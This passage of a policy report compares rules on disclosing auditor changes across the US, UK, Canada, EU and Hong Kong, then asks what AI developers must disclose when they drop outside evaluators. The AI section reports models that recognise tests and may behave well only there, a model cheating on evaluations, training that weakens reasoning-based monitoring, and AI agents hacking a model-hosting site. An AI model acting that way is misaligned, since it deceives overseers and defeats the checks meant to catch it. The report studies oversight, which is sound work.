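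Lei and colleagues matched each of their 1,761 disagreements with a similar auditor change that involved no disagreement, and found that new auditors charged higher fees to the companies that had disagreements. Big 4 firms added a larger premium than other auditors did. A company that disagrees with its auditor therefore faces higher fees as well as a lower share price, which should discourage disputes somewhat. It is unclear how much of this cost comes from public disclosure, because the new auditor must ask the old one about disagreements before accepting the work, and would probably charge a risky client more even if nothing had been published.

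### Settling quietly

Disclosure might also encourage a company and its auditor to settle a disagreement and keep working together until the dispute falls outside the look-back period, an effect the SEC did not want. The company knows that dismissing the auditor would make the disagreement public. The auditor wants to keep its client and avoid writing a letter that might lead to a lawsuit.

This is good for investors if the company gives way, because they get better accounts, but bad if the auditor does. Research that Lei and colleagues cite found that auditors are more likely to compromise where accounting standards are imprecise, which is also where it is hardest to tell an honest difference of opinion from a concession to a paying client.

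Even when a company and its auditor part, they may prefer to say little. Rietberg cites a 1985 SEC remark that some accountants may explain away the loss of a client to avoid ill will. An auditor can persuade itself that the company left over fees, or that the argument was too minor to mention. Lei and colleagues found that resignations involved disagreements more often than dismissals did. This is surely partly because auditors walk away from their riskiest clients, and Big 4 firms, which can replace a client more easily, were especially likely to resign after a disagreement. But an auditor that resigns also has less reason to be tactful, because it has given up on the relationship.

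A low count of reported disagreements fits several explanations, which have different implications for the accounts:

| Why few disagreements are reported | What it means for investors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and auditors seldom differ on serious matters | The accounts are probably sound | Hard to square with Burks and Stevens's finding that late dismissals lead to more restatements but no more disclosed disputes |
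| Companies give way and keep their auditors | The accounts improve, and the rule may deserve some credit | These cases never appear in reports of auditor changes |
| Auditors give way and keep their clients | The accounts get worse | These cases do not appear either |
| Companies change auditors and leave the dispute out | The reports mislead | Fits the same finding by Burks and Stevens |

The last explanation has the strongest evidence, but that evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has shown that the companies in the sample had disputes they should have reported. The second and third explanations may both be common. *Auditors' Life Cycle in Clients and Auditor Independence* (2024) suggests a version of the third, in which auditors are strict with new clients, which causes friction, and then relax once they feel secure, so disagreements decline. If so, a long period without disputes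 could indicate a weaker audit.

So a low count could mean that auditors and companies generally agree, that the rule has frightened companies into good behaviour, or that the rule has failed. Even a rule that deterred perfectly would produce no disagreements to report. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to see disputes at companies that kept their auditors, for example in audit working papers, which are confidential. The count does provide a minimum. By the database's classification, a disagreement came to light in 1,761 cases over 14 years, and investors might otherwise have learned of few of them.

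### The recommendation of 2008

The Treasury's Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession thought the rule's main fault was that it let companies withhold their reasons for changing auditors. It recommended that the SEC require every company that changes auditors to state the reason in plain English on Form 8-K within four days. The company would also say whether its audit committee agreed with the explanation, ask the former auditor whether it was accurate, and file any reply. The Advisory Committee expected this to help investors judge the quality of the accounts. It had also heard that openness would make audit committees choose auditors more carefully and increase competition among accounting firms.

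Support for revising the rule came from companies as well as investors. In a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, reported by CFO, 67% of 135 finance chiefs and controllers wanted the SEC to revise it. Grant Thornton argued that when companies don't explain why they changed auditors, every change looks like bad news, even though there are many good reasons for one. As a smaller rival of the Big 4, Grant Thornton stood to gain if companies could leave those firms without arousing suspicion.

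Two other large firms objected. Ernst & Young predicted that companies would give standard phrases of little use to investors, and it suggested adding to the list of objective events that companies must report. BDO Seidman said that an auditor has no basis for agreeing or disagreeing with management about why management dismissed it. That is true of motives, but an auditor could still correct a false statement of fact, such as a claim that it had refused to lower its fee. Ernst & Young's prediction is harder to answer, because companies already volunteer harmless reasons more readily than embarrassing ones, and a company made to give a reason would probably choose the most harmless true one.

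The committee also wanted accounting firms to tell the PCAOB when the partner in charge of an audit changed before normal rotation required it, and why. This would have covered a form of opinion shopping that Item 304 does not. Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers replied that partners often change for reasons unrelated to disputes, and BDO Seidman saw no benefit in notifying the PCAOB.

The SEC never adopted the recommendation on Form 8-K, so companies can still keep their reasons to themselves.

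Burks and Stevens doubt that another amendment would help, because earlier ones achieved so little. They suggest that the PCAOB and the SEC ask about dismissals in their regular examinations. The SEC has asked about a dismissal at least once, in 2010, when it wrote to Blue Wave Group to find out why the company had dismissed its auditor. According to Roddel, the company replied that the auditor had misled it about its expertise, that the partner was "vague and unhelpful", and that its main contact was still a student. The company also said it had kept the auditor longer than it wanted to because its annual report was due. This reply contains far more detail than a Form 8-K usually does, though it is only the company's account.

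## Choosing between this rule and the designs of other countries

The US rule lets a company dismiss its auditor for almost any reason and then write the first account of any dispute. Other countries differ on one or both points.

| Place and provision | Who gives the account | Who receives it | Can the company dismiss its auditor mid-term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Item 304 | The company, then the former auditor | The SEC and the public | Yes, for almost any reason |
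| UK, Companies Act 2006, sections 519 to 521 | The departing auditor | The company, its shareholders, the public register and the audit regulator | Only by a shareholder vote |
| Canada, National Instrument 51-102, section 4.11 | The company and both auditors | Securities regulators and the public | Under federal company law, only by a shareholder vote |
| EU, Directive 2006/43/EC, Article 38 | The company and the auditor | The audit oversight authority | Only on proper grounds, which exclude differences over accounting |
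| Hong Kong, Listing Rules 13.51(4) and 13.88 | The company, passing on what the auditor confirms | The public | Only by a shareholder vote |

The limits on dismissal are weaker than they look because directors can still persuade an auditor to resign. MOH Nippon's *Change of Auditor*, an October 2026 announcement, describes the "voluntary resignation" of an auditor that had just lost a competitive tender to keep the audit.

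### The auditor's statement in the UK

Section 519 requires an auditor leaving a public interest company to write a statement of its reasons and send it to the company. Public interest companies include any British company on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market. The statement must also give details of anything connected with the departure that the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors need to know about. A resigning auditor sends the statement with its resignation, and failing to provide one is an offence.

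Under section 520, the company then has 14 days to send copies to its shareholders or ask a court to stop publication. The court can stop it only if the auditor is using the statement to get "needless publicity for defamatory matter". Unless the auditor hears of a court application within 21 days, it has seven more days to file the statement at Companies House, the public register. The audit regulator also gets a copy. Because the auditor files the statement itself, a dishonest company cannot keep it from the public by failing to file it, which was Congressman Wyden's worry about the American letter. Under section 518, a resigning auditor can also make the directors call a shareholders' meeting to hear its explanation.

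Most of these statements are routine. When HaysMac left the media company Digitalbox in July 2026, it confirmed that no circumstances needed the attention of members or creditors, according to Digitalbox's *Change of auditor*. Braemar's *CHANGE OF AUDITOR* records that BDO supplied its statement to the shipping company after a tender.

Section 519's weakness is that it has no equivalent of Item 304's definition of a disagreement or its four reportable events. The auditor decides how much to disclose, and the same firm can disclose very different amounts from one resignation to the next. The Law Gazette reported that Crowe, a mid-sized accounting firm, resigned from Metamorph, a group of law firms, because it had been unable to obtain enough audit evidence, which is specific enough to be useful to a reader. When Crowe left the financial technology company Supply@ME, it gave reasons that would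 fit almost any resignation: a reassessment of risks and its unwillingness to continue (Supply@ME Capital, 2024).

### Quantum Data Energy and Crowe

Crowe resigned as auditor of Quantum Data Energy, a small British power company on the Main Market, on April 28, 2026, two days before the company's audited accounts were due. The company announced the resignation the next day in *Resignation of Auditor* (2026). It confirmed that it had received Crowe's section 519 notification but did not disclose why Crowe resigned. In a second announcement that day, *Temporary Suspension and Amendment to Equity Fundraise* (2026), it asked for trading in its shares to stop from May 1.

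Under the timetable in the Act, the company had until about May 12 to send Crowe's statement to shareholders or go to court. If it did not go to court, Crowe had until about May 25 to file the statement publicly. ACF Equity Research's *New Auditor & FRC Approval* (2026), a June 3 note by analysts whom the company pays, reported that no statement was visible at Companies House. A court application, a late filing or a delay at the registry would each explain its absence. The company mentioned no application when it next wrote about Crowe.

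Quantum Data Energy's *Company's Response to Former Auditor Resignation* (June 18, 2026) called Crowe's reasons for resigning "vague and expressed in hedged terms" and rejected them, again without quoting them. The company said that Crowe had given no warning, and that on April 23 the engagement partner was still writing about scheduling the final audit meeting for the following week. It said it had asked Crowe for details and received none. It was also considering legal action, and noted that Crowe faced fines and court cases.

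Investors thus saw the company rebut an argument that it had not shown them, and they have to infer Crowe's side from what the company conceded. Crowe did give reasons, and it remained auditor of the company's subsidiaries, which suggests that it objected to something at the parent company rather than across the whole business. The April 23 emails support the company's account if it described them fairly, though an auditor can discover a problem in five days. Crowe also had an obvious motive to hedge, because its former client was talking to lawyers.

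The company's best evidence is its own statement that both the new auditor and the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), had considered Crowe's reasons and the company's replies before the appointment went ahead. Even if that is accurate, it means only that the FRC saw no obstacle to another firm doing the audit, not that it found Crowe was wrong to leave.

The company appointed Parker Russell on June 2 and on August 5 published audited accounts showing revenue of about £1.6 million and a loss of £1.5 million (Quantum Data Energy, *Annual Financial Report*). In the meantime, it had lost the second stage of a share sale, which depended on trading resuming by July 15 (Quantum Data Energy, *Audit Timeline & Fundraise Update*, 2026). Trading did not resume until September 24 (Quantum Data Energy, *Restoration of Listing*, 2026), so shareholders could not sell on the exchange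 for almost five months.

Section 519 is meant to inform those shareholders, who also vote on the next auditor, but a statement addressed to them does little if hardly any of them use it. Quantum Data Energy's *Results of Reconvened AGM* reports that Parker Russell won 98.97% approval, but the proxies received covered only 1.47% of the company's shares.

Under Item 304, the company would have had until May 4 to state whether there had been any disagreement and to describe any reportable event. A letter from Crowe, the former auditor, would have been due by about May 18 if Crowe agreed to write one. Crowe might have been just as guarded, but it would have been answering specific questions, such as whether it had told the company that it could no longer rely on management, and those answers would have been harder to criticize as vague.

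### Three accounts in one Canadian file

Canada's securities regulators also have the company write the first account of an auditor's departure, but they involve more people. Within three days of the departure, the company must write a change-of-auditor notice, send it to the former auditor and ask for a letter in response. The former auditor must say whether it agrees with each statement in the notice, disagrees (and why) or has no basis to do either, and must deliver its letter within seven days of the departure. The new auditor also reviews the notice and writes a letter. The audit committee or board reviews the letters and approves the notice, and the company files the reporting package within 14 days. If the new auditor is appointed later, the appointment starts a similar timetable.

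The Canadian notice requires much the same information as Item 304, including settled disagreements and consultations with the new firm. But Canada closes two gaps in the American rule. A company with no reportable events must say so, so readers don't have to guess what silence means. And if the company does not file the package, the former auditor must write to it about the failure within three days and send the regulator a copy.

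BYT Holdings (2026), a company on the Canadian Securities Exchange, announced on December 1 that its auditor had resigned and that it had filed its change-of-auditor package. The company has to issue a news release describing the package only if there is a reportable event, so an investor who wants to check a change without one has to read the package itself.

Having three signatories makes an outright lie riskier but may do less to prevent evasion. The company drafts the text, and the new auditor has just accepted the client and has little wish to embarrass it. The former auditor can answer "no basis to agree or disagree", much as EY reportedly did at Super Micro. There is also no reason to expect the new auditor's letter to reveal a conversation that the auditor and the company would both prefer to keep private.

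### Forbidding the dismissal in the EU

The EU tries to prevent companies from dismissing auditors over disagreements, rather than only requiring an explanation afterward. Article 38 of the Audit Directive requires member states to ensure that companies dismiss auditors only on proper grounds, which do not include "divergence of opinions on accounting treatments or audit procedures". If an auditor is dismissed or resigns during its term, the company and the auditor must both give the oversight authority an adequate explanation.

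The UK wrote the EU's ban on dismissing auditors over accounting disagreements into its own law while it was a member. Under section 994 of the Companies Act, removing an auditor over such a disagreement counts as unfair prejudice to shareholders, who can take the matter to court.

At the invented company, the ban would let the auditor who objected to the $3 million sale maintain her objection in February without expecting to lose the client in March. This protection might matter because the companies that Lennox suspected of opinion shopping tended to dismiss their auditors near the year-end, when a European auditor would normally be partway through its term.

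But somebody has to prove that the company dismissed the auditor for being strict, and companies seldom write that down. The finance chief can complain about slow work or high fees instead, and national law determines whether those are proper grounds. The company can also wait for the auditor's term to end, because Article 38 does not oblige it to reappoint the auditor. Terms vary widely; French companies normally appoint auditors for six years, while German shareholders elect one every year. Even a one-year term has some value, because it protects the auditor who objected until they have given the opinion on the accounts in dispute.

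The public also learns less, because the explanations go to the authority and Article 38 does not require anyone to publish them. If a company's auditor resigned as Crowe did, investors would have to rely on national law or stock exchange rules to find out why.

### Reasons on demand in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's rules come closest to what the US Treasury's advisory committee recommended in 2008. Under Listing Rule 13.51(4), a company must promptly announce a change of auditor, the reasons for it and anything else that shareholders need to know, including what the outgoing auditor has confirmed. Under Rule 13.88, a company cannot remove an auditor mid-term without a shareholder vote, and it must send shareholders any written representations from the auditor before they vote.

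One such announcement came from Zhongxiruan Technology (stock code 1020), whose auditor resigned on November 25, 2026 because the two could not agree on a fee. According to 东方财富网's *中细软科技核数师辞任 因审计费用分歧* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the auditor had asked for HK$1.3 million for the 2026 audit. The board proposed a replacement that had quoted HK$1.15 million, and shareholders had to approve the appointment. The outgoing auditor confirmed in its resignation letter that nothing else was unresolved.

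This is more than an American company would have to disclose, and it may be the whole story. But audit fees partly reflect risk, so an auditor that has become uneasy about a client can quote a higher fee, let the client refuse it, and truthfully say it left over money. A disagreement about fees is well suited to become a standard phrase of the kind Ernst & Young predicted in 2008, because it is so often true. The auditor's confirmation is the useful part of the Hong Kong design because a second party has to stand behind the claim that there is nothing more to disclose, but it doesn't help if the auditor also prefers to leave quietly.

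### A body that rules on the accounting

None of these rules decides whether the company or its auditor was right about the accounts. Rietberg thought in 1988 that this was the real defect of disclosure, because investors learn that the two disagreed but not which treatment was correct. He also compared disclosure to a scarlet letter, arguing that companies and auditors avoid calling anything a disagreement when the word brings public suspicion.

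His remedy was a network of regional Accounting Issue Inquiry Centers under the SEC, which he developed from an idea of the accountant Robert Sack. An auditor and client facing a hard question would submit the facts and pay a fee, and a team of four or five would answer within days or weeks. State accounting associations would appoint the members, who might include bankers, academics and investment analysts as well as accountants. The centre would publish its ruling, which would bind that client but set no precedent, like the US tax authority's letter rulings for individual taxpayers. An auditor who followed a ruling would be protected from liability if the centre had received all the relevant information.

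A ruling discourages opinion shopping because it is binding. Once a centre has ruled that the $3 million profit belongs in 2026, no honest successor can accept it in 2025, so the company would bear the costs of switching auditors and gain nothing. The ruling would also help an auditor who might otherwise give in to keep the client, a problem that reports of departures cannot address because the auditor stays. If the auditor was wrong, the company would get its accounting without having to change firms.

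Rietberg expected critics to object that auditors would avoid the centres for fear of losing. He answered that skipping a doubtful question would expose them to lawsuits, and that Congress could add a specific penalty if necessary. If too many questions arrived, the fee would discourage trivial ones and the centres could decline others. He wasn't worried that centres might contradict one another, which he saw as a form of experiment. That seems too relaxed, because companies would have a reason to get their questions heard in any region that became known for leniency.

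The larger limit is that a centre can rule only on the facts it receives. It could have decided whether the manufacturer in Rietberg's example had to consolidate its research subsidiary, but not whether EY should believe Super Micro's managers. Managers who mislead their auditor would presumably mislead the centre too. The SEC never set up the centres. Companies can ask its chief accountant's office about a difficult transaction, but doing so is voluntary and the answers are not normally public.

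### What each design gives up

The choice depends partly on which kind of dispute a regulator fears most. Rietberg's centres would help most with disputes over a method, but they would move a professional judgement to a committee that never sees the company's books at first hand. The EU ban is cheaper and needs no new body, but it forgoes public information and limits the company's freedom to replace an auditor that really is poor.

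When an auditor stops trusting the people it deals with, a centre has nothing to rule on, and a ban on dismissal doesn't help because the auditor wants to leave. The auditor's willingness to explain itself then matters most. The UK gives the auditor the authority to explain, but the explanations are less precise. In Canada the auditor responds to each statement, but the response can take two weeks and the company writes the statements. Hong Kong gets a reason every time, though many of the reasons will be bland. The American rule has the sharpest questions and the shortest deadline for the company's report, but it lets the company answer first and cannot make the former auditor answer.

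A regulator could avoid some of these losses by requiring the departing auditor to write the statement, as in the UK, and also to answer yes or no to each of Item 304's categories. Crowe could still have been brief, but its former client would have found it harder to call the reasons vague. The auditor would need protection from lawsuits over honest answers, like the protection Section 10A already gives for confidential reports to the SEC.

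## Finding out what AI developers must now disclose about outside evaluators

An investor can learn from the SEC's public files, usually within a week, that a company has lost its auditor. As of December 2026, there is no similar public record of whether an AI developer has dropped an evaluator or had a dispute with one. A developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, and an evaluator is an outside organisation that tests those models or reviews the developer's safety claims. The rules now in force call for information about developers' use of evaluators, but none requires a developer to announce that it has changed evaluators or explain why. Most of what the public knows about disagreements comes from evaluators whose contracts let them publish.

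### Who evaluates and who pays

The best-known evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, says in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

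METR, a nonprofit, relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free model access from them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), another nonprofit, has a similar policy. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of recent work, Brundage has suggested a rule for the wider industry under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors.

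A developer can't threaten METR with the loss of a fee, but it can withhold access, and METR could then test only what the public can use. METR's staff acknowledged in their *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that their work depends on good relations with companies. They said they had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", but they stood by their conclusions.

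Outside evaluators' access varies a great deal. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and believes that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in a sealed computing environment where Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's inner workings. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google its results in confidence, so the public learned how the method worked but not how the model scored.

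### What the contracts allow

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually give outside evaluators access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. The paper calls for standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Concern about the same practice led the SEC to tighten its disclosure rule in 1988.

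Confidentiality can hide that an evaluation took place. When METR tests an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved may know the developer's name (METR, 2026). If the testing stops before the model is released, outsiders may never learn that it began.

METR's assessment of early 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its terms let any participating company "exit silently" until that company approved the use of its private information. Outsiders would therefore not know if a fifth company had joined and left, though nothing suggests that one did. Participants could also redact or anonymise their private information, and METR disclosed this only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies could not block the final report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

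METR's terms with Anthropic have changed quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic read the text before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic was checking for leaked secrets rather than approving the conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not use the veto, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, record that Anthropic still had a veto over their review in October and made no redactions.

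Readers can't tell from published reviews how often a developer vetoes publication, because blocked reviews are never released. Anthropic reduced this problem in March by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If Anthropic had then blocked the review, people would have noticed that it never appeared.

The terms changed again in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but kept the right to redact any of it. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

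### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires independent audits starting in 2028.

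| Rule | Does the developer have to name the evaluator? | What happens to the findings? | Does it have to report a change or disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, only describe the extent of outside involvement | The developer summarises its risk assessments and their results | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in effect, to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office gets any available reports, subject to confidentiality | No, though a report may reveal a disagreement |
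| Illinois, SB 315 | MINT Research mentions no such duty | The developer publishes a summary of each audit | MINT Research mentions no such duty |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The summary must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could probably satisfy this requirement by writing that two outside groups had tested the model. It would not have to name them, publish their conclusions or mention a third group that had refused to give a conclusion.

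The developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties, and must justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. If it stopped outside testing, it would probably have to explain why. Replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one would probably not change the framework, unless the framework named the strict one.

SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer would therefore risk a penalty by claiming the support of an evaluator that had criticised its model. But the law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer, not an outside evaluator who might want to contradict the developer's claim.

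New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Losing an evaluator is not a safety incident under either law.

The EU Code is more demanding. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, with adequate access, information and time. Exceptions apply if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In a report to the AI Office, the developer must explain why it chose its evaluator, or why it had none, and include any available evaluators' reports. Officials could therefore compare two of these reports, notice a change of evaluator and ask about it. The public generally sees a summary at most, so the Code has the same limitation as the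 EU's rule on dismissing financial auditors.

Illinois is the first of the four to require an outside audit. From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a high-level summary, according to MINT Research. These developers will have much the same relationship with their auditors as public companies have with their accountants, including choosing the auditor themselves. If the summaries name the auditor, readers will be able to see, perhaps a year late, that a developer has changed auditors, but not whether the two disagreed.

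### Standards that developers adopt by choice

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Developers can agree to these conditions in a contract, but otherwise have no duty to follow them.

The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practices but does not set rules. Members may ask an outsider to check their own tests, run different tests, or supply expertise that their staff lack. They favour independent judgement, but also recommend giving assessors only the information they need. The Forum offers no procedure for disputes and no advice on what to tell the public when a developer stops using an assessor. Its description suggests that some departures would matter less than others. A biologist who helped to design one test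 is closer to a supplier than to an auditor, and a developer might replace her for ordinary reasons.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while changing evaluators every month.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to an audit committee may be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board. The trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi from that month. The trustees may simply have thought the reviews METR was already doing were enough.

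### Where METR and Anthropic have differed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain unusually detailed public disagreements between an evaluator and a developer. Anthropic argues in the risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's argument.

One recurring argument is about tests for misbehaviour. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only for the test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In 2025 METR thought Anthropic overstated how far it could rule this out for Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had "largely mitigated" such risks for Claude Opus 4.6 by generating new test scenarios for each run. METR expected models to recognise those scenarios as artificial too, and recommended measuring how often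 they did. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

The 2025 review also led Anthropic to revise its report. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which works less well if training has taught the model what not to write. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that it might not have been. If this had happened between a company and its auditor, it might have counted as a settled disagreement, which Item 304 covers, or as a first impression based on incomplete facts, which it does not.

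Anthropic and METR disagreed most sharply over a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It wrote that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had initially called this likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR replied that Anthropic's wording "somewhat overstates the results" and that the follow-up might have pressured the employees.

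METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was fifteen who put the chance below 50% and one with no answer. The form also couldn't separate low estimates from moderate ones, because its most reassuring option was a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. However, summaries of the follow-up conversations gave METR no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

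In its original review, METR (2026) classed the miscount as a significant issue and found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research.

The most recent difference concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's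 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close that estimate was to two.

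Readers can't settle the question themselves because they can't see most of the important evidence. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but a developer could use it to justify redacting almost anything useful. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had the evidence, were very unsure how to interpret it.

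METR also shows how its disagreements with Anthropic develop. For the March review, it published both its original text and an updated one, and listed two significant issues and six minor ones that Anthropic's revisions had resolved. Financial auditors do not normally publish their objections to a client's first draft. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic changed in response to METR's objections, including points the two no longer dispute. METR and Anthropic may seem to disagree more than other evaluators and developers because they publish more.

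### When evaluators stop short of a conclusion

An evaluator may also decline to give an opinion, much as an auditor can issue a disclaimer. Apollo Research did so for Claude Opus 4.6. When it tested early versions in January 2026, the model often remarked that it was probably in a test. Apollo said it decided not to give a formal assessment because it thought it would learn little about the model's real behaviour without much more work. It did not cite a disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, the technical document it published with the model.

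Lack of time also limits outside evaluations. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in April 2025. METR called this a relatively short time and warned that more effort might have gotten better performance from the model.

A company and its outside evaluator can also agree to leave a question out. In August 2026, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's AI agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training. In its own analysis, published on the same day, OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. Michael Chen, an adviser to California's emergency services office, then called for a "third-party deep dive" into that question. METR had disclosed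 the limit on its investigation to readers.

None of these cases is evidence that a developer dropped an evaluator for being too strict. An evaluator might test one model and not the next because of a dispute, a full schedule or a change in what the developer needed to test, and neither side normally has to disclose the reason.

### Why securities law does not fill the gap

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and some other developers, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are already public. Item 304 covers only a company's financial auditor, so once Anthropic was public, it would have to report losing its accounting firm but not losing METR, even if METR left because it no longer trusted Anthropic's managers and said so in the words EY used about Super Micro. Hiring one firm to both audit the accounts and evaluate the models would not help much, because a dispute about whether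 a model is safe is not in itself a disagreement under Item 304.

Public companies must also disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for AI by comparing 1,901 harmful incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the flow of reliable information. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

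The study did not look at evaluators, but the same test of importance to investors would apply to losing one. A developer that promotes itself as safe might have to disclose that its main evaluator had quit. But the developer would decide for itself whether it had to, and might think it enough to warn generally that outside experts may disagree with its safety assessments. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the SEC has declined to write specific disclosure rules for AI.

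Securities fraud law is more useful when a developer has already chosen to talk about its evaluators. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's main antifraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A developer could face a lawsuit for misleading investors if it advertised METR's reviews to them after METR had left in protest. A developer that had never mentioned METR would be much safer, so a cautious developer has some reason to tell investors less about its evaluators.

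## Drafting a disclosure rule for evaluators that AI developers drop

No published proposal appears to require an AI developer to announce that it has lost an evaluator and explain any dispute between them, though a few come close. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that would show each developer's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Readers could see that a developer had changed lead auditors, but not why. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside verifier that reports to the Commerce Department at least every six months. Its section on verifiers has no clause about replacing one, and it doesn't settle whether a verifier that loses the job in the fifth month must still file a report. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in a House committee.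 The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would have the verifier publish a summary of its findings, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose a change of verifier.

The rule below was therefore written for this report. It follows Item 304 clause by clause, except where auditors have something that evaluators lack, such as agreed standards or a standard opinion. The two bills supply some of the replacements.

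### One model, two results

Suppose a developer's published safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The developer's staff run 100 of these tasks, stop each attempt after an hour, and count 38 successes. An outside evaluator runs the same tasks, allows eight hours for each, and counts 57. The evaluator reports its result on May 6, 2027 and recommends even longer tests.

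The developer replies that few attackers would pay for eight-hour attempts and that its own figure stands. The evaluator's contract expires on Friday, May 14, without either side cancelling it. The developer doesn't renew it and plans to release the model the following Tuesday without the extra safeguards.

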